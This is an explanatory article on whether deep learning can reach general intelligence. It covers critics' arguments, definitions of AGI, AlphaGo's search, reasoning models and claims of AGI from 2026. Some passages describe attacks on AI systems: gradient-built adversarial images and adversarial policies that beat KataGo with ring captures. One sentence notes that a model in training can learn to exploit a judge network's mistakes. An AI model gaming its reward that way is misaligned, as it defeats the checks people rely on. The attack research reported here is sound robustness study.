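# Can deep learning reach human-level general intelligence? What it lacked after perception and Go, and what it still lacks

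## Deep learning, general intelligence and the claim of a gap

Deep learning builds AI systems by training neural networks with many layers. A program adjusts the numbers inside the network, step by step, to reduce an error or raise a reward. Since 2012, deep learning has produced most of the best-known results in AI, from image recognition and the Go program AlphaGo to the language models behind chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do, or learn to do, anything a human can.

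Between about 2016 and 2018, when image recognition worked well and AlphaGo could outplay the best humans, a number of researchers argued that more success of this kind would not produce AGI. They said that deep learning finds patterns, but that reasoning, acting independently and deciding in open-ended situations require something else. Since nobody had yet invented it, they concluded that human-level AI was far away. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs a series of AI tests, was still contrasting superhuman skill at Go and image recognition with the efficient learning of new skills, which it considered missing.

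### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Layers of simple units connect the two. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the answer on. Training changes the weights. Once they are fixed, the network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs.

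Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient, and back-propagation is the algorithm that computes it efficiently. The program then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is gradient descent, and modern training repeats this step a vast number of times.

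In a 1997 experiment, which he describes in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, so that an input of 12 should give an output of 12. In a minimal version, each number has four binary digits, standing for eight, four, two and one, so 6 is 0110. The network has one weight per digit, and each output digit is the input digit times its weight. All weights start at 0.2.

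When the model is given the number 6, its output for the fours digit is 0.2 but should be 1. If the error is ½(output − target)², its slope with respect to the weight is (output − target) × input, which is (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −0.8. Moving the weight by half that amount in the opposite direction raises it from 0.2 to 0.6. The next three examples whose fours digit is 1 raise it to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

If the network trains only on 2, 4, 8 and 12, its weights for the eights, fours and twos digits all climb towards 1. It then copies 6 and 14 correctly although neither was among its examples, which is what generalising means. But it gets 15 wrong. Every training number was even, so the input for the ones digit was always 0. The slope for that digit's weight is a multiple of the input, so it was always 0 too, and the weight stayed at 0.2. Given 15, the network outputs three digits close to 1 and a last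 digit of 0.2, which round to 1110, or 14.

The networks Marcus actually trained had a hidden layer and many more connections, but they gave the same result. They were right on the even numbers they had seen and on some they had not, but wrong on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they produced 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus says the networks could interpolate between their examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and he regards this as the root of most of deep learning's problems.

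The toy version also shows how much depends on what the builder wires in. Had all four digits shared a single weight, practice on the twos digit would have fixed the ones digit too, and 15 would have come out right. Image networks use exactly this trick, under the name of convolution: the same weights apply at every position, so a network that has learned to detect a circle in the top left corner also detects it in the bottom right. Marcus grants this, and objects that the fix covers only one class of problem. (One can say something for the network here. Nothing in a list of even numbers rules out the rule "the last digit is always 0". People guess that the rule is copying because they bring that idea with them.)

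A network produces an output only when it receives an input. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, where it observes a situation, chooses an action, observes the result and continues. The software around the model is called the harness, and it sets the model's tools, its memory and the input it receives at each step.

### Three definitions of AGI

"Anything a human can do" is too loose to settle an argument, and the more precise definitions disagree about what to measure.

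OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard concerns output, regardless of how a system acquired its skill or whether it thinks like a human. The charter does not specify how to count work, including whether to count plumbing and nursing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by the company's chief executive, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

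ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". This draws on the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it needs and how much the new task differs from earlier ones. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition because developers can "buy" skill. With unlimited training data they can raise performance on almost any fixed task, and the score then reflects the data more than the system's ability to learn. This is a good reason not to equate skill with intelligence, but it doesn't count against the charter's economic definition for someone who mainly wants to know what will happen to jobs.

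A third approach tests for breadth. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities out of ten points each, taking the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills and economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a high total would not be enough, since an AI would need to reach parity across the whole profile. It adds that the definition does not settle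 whether performance that depends on a human prompt should count.

Some systems would meet one of these definitions and fail another. Software that outperformed people at most paid work, after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, would satisfy the charter but fail ARC Prize's test of efficiency. A machine that picked up skills as quickly as a bright child, but had not yet learned a trade, would pass that test without satisfying the charter. An AI that forgot each day's work overnight might still do well-paid work with the help of written notes, but it would lose all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' points for memory storage.

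### The argument as its critics put it

The case against deep learning as a route to AGI has four steps:

1. Deep learning fits functions to data: it learns a mapping from inputs to outputs that agrees with many examples.
2. Recognising images and playing Go come down to fitting such a function.
3. Reasoning, autonomy and open-ended decisions do not.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs further inventions, and since nobody has them yet, it is far off.

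This combines claims from several people, not all of whom endorsed the whole. The engineer Brandon Rohrer, in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, a talk at the AGI-16 conference in 2016, summed up deep learning as finding patterns, specifically weighted combinations of inputs. Oren Etzioni, in *The Pitfalls of Deep Learning*, written after AlphaGo's success while he was running the Allen Institute for AI, called it "merely a tool for classifying items into categories", or for predicting a number. Marcus's description is similar, though in a footnote he sets aside other uses, such as generating images, as less popular and outside his scope. Those uses have since become common.

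Deep learning does fit functions, but this is a weaker limit than it sounds, because any behavior can be described as a function. A good lawyer's conduct, for example, is a mapping from situations to actions. Marcus himself accepts that with infinite data a deep network could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, and that the outputs can stand for words, places on a Go board or virtually anything else. Only experiments can show whether a network of practical size can learn a particular function from existing data.

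Critics replied by distinguishing fitting a function from representing a model. A function fitted to past measurements may predict the height of the water in a harbour to the centimetre, given the date and time. But it is useless for predicting what will happen once engineers build a barrier across the harbour mouth, because no past measurement includes a barrier. Somebody with a model of the moon's pull, the shape of the basin and the flow through the entrance can work out the answer without having seen a single case. A model makes it possible to answer "why" and "what if" questions, and the critics held that reasoning consists largely of those. In their view, a system without models can do well only where the future resembles its data. But this reply concerns the inside of a system, while most of the evidence concerns behaviour. A function fitted to thousands of harbours, some of them with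 barriers, might end up computing something very like the model.

Etzioni called AlphaGo a phenomenal technical achievement, but he compared people who saw it as a step towards general intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and shouts that he is on his way to the moon. He pointed out that games supply large amounts of labelled data, and that people had chosen AlphaGo's input format and output categories. Once researchers can define an objective and turn a task into an optimisation problem, he expected them to solve it eventually. But many problems do not come in that form. His example was the meaning of a single sentence, which nobody knows how to write down formally.

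Rohrer argued that the planning in the Go and chess programs came from tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and not from the networks. If that is right, playing Go took more than finding patterns.

Rohrer described what was missing only in terms of observable behaviour, with human performance as the threshold. A self-driving car trained in the United States would need far more than a five-minute lesson to drive in Britain. Networks played Atari games very well when the current screen determined the right move, but very badly when a game required a series of actions. Networks could find a cat anywhere in a picture, but could not detect the similarity between things whose pixels differed. To measure adaptation, he suggested letting a human and a computer each play ten games of chess and then having them play each other. This test is close to ARC Prize's definition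 of AGI, and Rohrer proposed it three years before Chollet published his definition.

Marcus's paper makes the case most fully. His ten concerns fall into three groups, according to which ability he thinks deep learning lacks.

| Missing ability | Marcus's concerns about deep learning | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little experience and carrying it over | It needs too much data; what it learns transfers poorly; it presumes a stable world | A program trained on the Atari game Breakout failed after researchers changed the height of the paddle |
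| Reasoning with structured knowledge | It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses; it struggles with open-ended inference; it makes little use of prior knowledge; it does not separate causation from correlation | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? |
| Dependability | Its workings are opaque; its answers are not fully trustworthy; it is hard to engineer with | Distracting sentences added to a text cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75% to 36% |

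Marcus discusses autonomy and open-ended decisions throughout the paper, though neither has its own entry among his ten concerns. He writes that no training set will tell us whether a student should major in mathematics or neuroscience, or how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. He also describes his daughter deciding to climb through the gap in the back of a chair and then working out how to do it. He thinks a system that could set its own goals like that, and reason about them abstractly, might bring major progress quickly.

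The paper's evidence is good evidence about the networks of 2017. Most were small by later standards, and their builders trained each one for a single task. Marcus seems to have been aware of this limitation, since nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far". He had no failed experiment to report on common-sense questions like the one about the polyester shirt, because as far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning on them. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit rules and variables.

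Rohrer, Etzioni and Marcus list abilities that were missing, but such a list isn't enough to conclude that human-level general intelligence is "decades away". That also depends on how hard the missing abilities are to invent and whether they really require separate inventions.

### A network alone, or a network with search, tools and memory

Rohrer's remark about tree search shows that the term "deep learning" is ambiguous in this debate. It can mean a trained network by itself, which takes an input and returns an output. It can also mean a system built around a trained network, with additions such as a search procedure, a calculator, a web browser or a file for notes. AlphaGo was a system of the second kind. A critic who credits deep learning with mastering Go is therefore counting search as part of deep learning, and cannot consistently exclude planning from its abilities just because planning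 relies on search.

If "deep learning" means only the bare network, the claim that AGI needs more than deep learning is easy to accept, but it implies very little about timing, because the missing parts might already exist. Tree search is decades older than AlphaGo, and notes files are not new either. If the term also covers what is attached to the network, the claim is much stronger, because it means that no combination of trained networks and known parts will be enough. Marcus makes the weaker claim. A language model that succeeds by writing a program and running it is, at least in part, the kind of hybrid he recommended, so it would be odd to count its success against him.

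Developers have little interest in the boundary. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman says that whether a system's memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad where the model writes things down is a detail. He cares more about whether the whole system can learn from a user and adapt. He adds that the scratchpad has gone further than seemed reasonable.

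The attachments can matter a great deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions: 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Anyone describing what "the network" can do has to say which score they mean. I think the wider reading is better for judging present-day agents, but these agents differ from AlphaGo in a way that favours deep learning. AlphaGo's engineers prescribed the search, whereas an agent built on a language model uses its notes file and calculator only when the model's output calls for them, and the skill of using them well comes largely from training.

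### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In the interview with Stratechery, he said the threshold might have been the previous model, Astra, or the next one. He had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

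Five days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, and his post also pointed to the Nvidia hardware used in training Astra (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such declaration of the year.

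Researchers' views on AGI depend on how they define it. George Musser collected several of these views for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They weren't especially good, but generality is separate from skill; a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without being general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't answer this objection about efficiency. The model needed few actions inside each game, but it had already received an enormous amount of training.

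In April 2026, ARC Prize stated in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that "We do not yet have AGI", citing its data on 458 human participants as proof. When Astra nearly completed the same test in September, the foundation cautioned that even a full score should not count as proof of AGI. The caution is reasonable, but it means that the test used to show a gap could not show that the gap had closed.

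AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published its reply on September 10. Its answer on whether AGI had arrived was that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so the society compared Astra's published results with more than a dozen tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Many of the tests had never been run on Astra. The society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but the solution came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and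 verified it.

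## How deep learning learned to see and to play Go

### From edges to objects

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs labeled photographs by choosing from 1,000 kinds of object. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong only if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network that had an error rate of 15.3%, according to the results page of ImageNet (2012). The runner-up's rate was 26.2%. The Toronto entry used some extra training pictures, but a version without them still reached 16.4%, so the extra data explains little of the gap.

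The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used the usual method of the time, which was to train a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed summaries of the texture, colour and edges in each patch of an image. The Toronto network learned its own features from raw pixel values. It had 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, and training took about a week on two graphics processors.

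Besides sharing its weights across positions, a convolutional layer limits each unit to a small patch of the image. For example, a unit might cover three by three pixels, with weights of +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. On an evenly lit patch the weighted sum is 0. If the left column is bright (1) and the right column dark (0), it is 3. Applying these weights across the whole picture gives a map of its vertical edges, and other sets of weights give maps of other edges and colours. The next layer works on those maps in the same way, so a unit there can respond to a corner, where a horizontal edge meets a vertical one. Units in each further layer cover a larger part of the picture. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) describes a network that recognises hot dogs, in which the first units respond to edges, later ones to corners and shapes,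 and eventually some to an open or a closed bun. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produces these stages, because they reduce the labelling error.

By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 5%, about level with estimates for careful human labellers.

### Adversarial images

The same networks turned out to be easy to fool. Changing a single pixel, or adding noise too faint for a person to notice, can make a network give a completely different label to an image it had labeled correctly. Researchers call such altered images adversarial.

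An attacker can make an adversarial image by using the gradient to change the picture instead of the network's weights. The attacker computes how the output changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels.

A simple sum shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose an output unit adds up the 10,000 pixels of a small picture, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the total by only 0.0001, but together they raise it by 1. Random noise of the same strength looks no different, but it mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A real network is more complicated, but it responds to very small changes in much the same way.

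Adversarial images show that a network can label nearly every photograph as people do and still use different evidence. Its label may depend on thousands of faint clues that mean nothing to a human. Adversarial images don't fit very well with Marcus's diagnosis that networks fail when they have to extrapolate, because each is almost identical to an image the network gets right. But they hardly ever arise unless somebody looks for them, so they did not stop image recognition from being useful.

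MIT Technology Review also reported that, with no attacker involved, a captioning program described a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. The magazine called neural nets "thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers".

Researchers have tried many defences. The most natural is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. It stopped the early attacks, which changed the image in one step, so attackers began changing it in several smaller steps. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of such models, describes a cycle in which each defence counters particular attacks until new ones defeat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still described image classifiers as sensitive to adversarial attacks.

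### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to check, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Chess programs searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. Nobody had found a formula that worked well enough for Go.

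AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to reduce the amount of searching it had to do. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the search could skip most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to play every line to the end.

DeepMind's researchers first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games between people on an internet server. It predicted the next move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program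 that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The researchers first trained the value network on complete human games, where neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result. The network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on only one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, which means the network was almost as accurate on positions it had not seen.

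Tree search combines the networks. It runs thousands of simulations, and each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves. At every position on the way, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the position and a is one of the legal moves in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried this move so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
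- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and "total visits" is the sum of these numbers over all moves from s.
- c is a constant. A higher c makes the program explore more.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

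Suppose there are only two legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations from this position. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 20 visits and an average of 0.05. The square root of 100 is 10, so A scores 0.10 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.186. B scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.193. The program therefore tries B next, although A has the higher average result so far. If that simulation ends in a loss, B's average falls to 0 and its score to about 0.137, and the program goes back to A.

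When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo estimates the winner once with the value network and once by playing the game to the end with a cruder policy that takes two millionths of a second per move. It averages the two estimates and uses the result to update Q and N for every move that led to the position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which in the example is A.

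AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the one trained through self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, a result many had thought at least ten years away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

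### AlphaGo Zero and the share of search

Etzioni objected that games supply large amounts of labelled data. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, needed no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random.

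The training works because search improves on the network that guides it. For each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's estimate of it. π(a) is the share of visits that move a received in the search, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The first term trains the network to predict winners, and the second trains it to suggest immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. A third, small term keeps the weights from growing too large. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

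After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

The researchers also trained an identical network to predict human players' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some previously unknown ones more often.

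The researchers trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

*truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the ratings of the best human players. Search accounts for 2,130 points of AlphaGo Zero's rating. If the Elo formula holds over a gap that large, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

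This supports Rohrer's remark that the planning came from tree search. But a network that only played its most probable move was close in strength to the program that had beaten the European champion, so pattern finding alone could produce strong play. Subtracting the network's rating from the full program's doesn't separate the contributions of pattern finding and search. The network learned from the results of searches, so search also contributed to its 3,055, and search without a good network had never got beyond strong amateur play.

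### What made Go suitable for deep learning

Silver and colleagues write that they gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. This includes very little about how to play well. Most of the help came from four features of the game itself.

- **A perfect simulator.** The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so the search is never wrong about what a move does to the board.
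- **A clear score.** Every finished game has a winner, and a short program can work out who it is.
- **Full information.** Both players can see the whole board, so the position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game.
- **Unlimited practice.** The 40-day version played 29 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years.

Critics distinguish between fitting a function and having a model. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge which positions were good, but it could work out the result of a move only because programmers had given it a simulator, an exact model of the game that it did not have to learn.

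Later programs succeeded without some of these features. DeepMind's MuZero played Go at a superhuman level by searching with a model of the game that it had learned itself. *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020) recounts how AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft, a strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map. Both programs still had a clear score and vast amounts of practice, which suggests that these two features matter most. Many problems in mathematics and programming also have a clear score, because an automatic check can supply a verifiable reward. Driving has neither a perfect simulator nor a simple score.

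### Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

AlphaGo's successors look unbeatable by anyone who plays Go well, but certain kinds of bad play can beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained another program, the adversary, entirely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not read its weights.

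The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It steered KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

So they trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when no empty point is left next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large group in a ring and then captures it. It won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary still won 97.3% of the games. Even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move,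 which take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, but its method is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone.

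During these games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99%, then collapses, often one move before the capture. This helps explain why search is a weak remedy. Search relies on the network's estimates, so if the network rates a doomed ring as safe, most of the simulated lines look good. Search corrects the mistake only when it reaches the capture.

Self-play had left a gap in KataGo's training data, much like the one in Marcus's list of even numbers. Copies of KataGo had no incentive to form rings, so the training games rarely showed what happens to one. In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to fix this by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

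In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others, by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | How well new adversaries did |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, which KataGo's developer continued and extended | A new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations per move against the May 2024 version. A different kind of attack had won 91% at 512 simulations against the December 2023 version |
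| Nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo trained against them | The last adversary won 42% at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained one won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096 |
| A vision transformer, a different kind of network, in place of the convolutional one | A ring attack won 78% at 65,536 simulations |

The third test showed that the weakness does not require convolution, because the transformer had it too. KataGo's developer had suspected convolution because each unit works on a small patch of the board, whereas a transformer does not work patch by patch. The convolutional network might therefore have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent with identical habits does little to push a program to explore.

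For the debate about general intelligence, the failed repairs to KataGo are more telling than the original weakness. Marcus's networks were never trained on odd numbers, but later versions of KataGo were trained on many rings and still lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape. A beginner who hears the trick explained once can defend against all of them, because the beginner has learned a general idea where the network has learned a number of separate cases.

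However, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The contest was also uneven in a way that no human player has to face, because the adversary could practise for as long as it liked against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats.

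### What Go did and did not show about general intelligence

The Go programs undermined part of the critics' argument. Judging a Go position had seemed to require intuition that nobody could write down, but a network learned to do it. Planning, which pattern finding lacked, came from a known method that worked well with the network, so at least one missing ability did not require a new invention. AlphaGo Zero also showed that a learning system can go beyond what people know if it can generate its own experience. Even the earlier AlphaGo, on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, had played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake and players later admired.

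The programs did not show that skill at one task carries over to others. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and in chess it won 28 games and drew 72 against the champion program Stockfish. But it trained a new network from scratch for each game, so each trained program was narrow even though the learning method was fairly general. Hsu cites an earlier game-playing system, IBM's Watson, as a warning. Watson beat human contestants on the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. IBM then hoped to use it for medical diagnosis, but it struggled with inconsistent health records and could not draw useful comparisons between patients.

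Go also did not show that deep learning could learn quickly. Hinton, whose work had helped advance deep learning, argued in 2019 that reinforcement learning was too inefficient to lead to human-level intelligence, because people cannot speed up time to get more practice. Rohrer's test allows each side ten practice games, and after ten games AlphaGo Zero was still playing at random. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By then it had played about 200,000 games, based on that run's average speed.

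## Reasoning in steps

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and effortless, and lets a person recognise a face or follow a simple sentence. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and works in steps, as most people must to multiply 37 by 48. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used this distinction to describe what neural networks lacked. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that deep learning was most successful at system 1 tasks and that its use for system 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". They expected larger models to work a lot better, but thought scaling alone would not fix this weakness.

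In a later article, *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio wrote that people can pick out the right pieces of knowledge and combine them into an explanation or a plan. A text generator only learns to predict the next word, and he saw nothing in that training that would make it keep track of concepts and how they relate. He thought researchers would have to build this ability in, and he proposed a network that assembles a graph of concepts one piece at a time. Deep learning systems did come to reason in deliberate steps, but they wrote those steps as ordinary text.

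### Writing out the working

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network runs once through its layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run has the same number of layers, so a model that answers immediately uses no more layers on a hard question than on an easy one.

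In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight solved examples in front of each question. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Google's model PaLM solved 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers and 56.9% when they included the working, with the same weights. Small models gained little or nothing from seeing the working.

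Writing out intermediate steps makes it easier for a network to multiply 37 by 48. To answer immediately, it has to produce 1776 in a few runs. If it first writes that 37 × 40 is 1480 and 37 × 8 is 296, it only has to add the two results. Each step is close to something the network can do by pattern recognition alone, and the text stores the intermediate results.

### Training with verifiable rewards

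Those models had learned to show their working by imitating people's writing during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Published solutions rarely include false starts, so the models had few to imitate. Pretraining also teaches a model to produce likely text, whether or not the answer is right.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American school students, o1 averaged 74%, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning but published very little about the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

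DeepSeek's researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote several attempts, and a program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests. This check produced a verifiable reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

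The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages, with a limit on how much one update can change the probabilities.

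A correct attempt gets more weight when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The useful questions are therefore those the model gets right sometimes but not always.

This signal is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even the tokens of a blunder that didn't make the answer wrong. It still works because blunders are more common in wrong attempts than in right ones, so training over many questions makes them less likely.

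DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained in this way alone, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same AIME. Its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. It began to revisit earlier steps and switch approaches. It also mixed languages mid-argument, so DeepSeek added further training to make the final R1 readable.

Bengio was right that something had to be added to next-word prediction. Researchers added reinforcement learning, which had already produced AlphaGo, but they kept the same kind of network and didn't have to design a graph of concepts.

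### Why more thinking time raises accuracy

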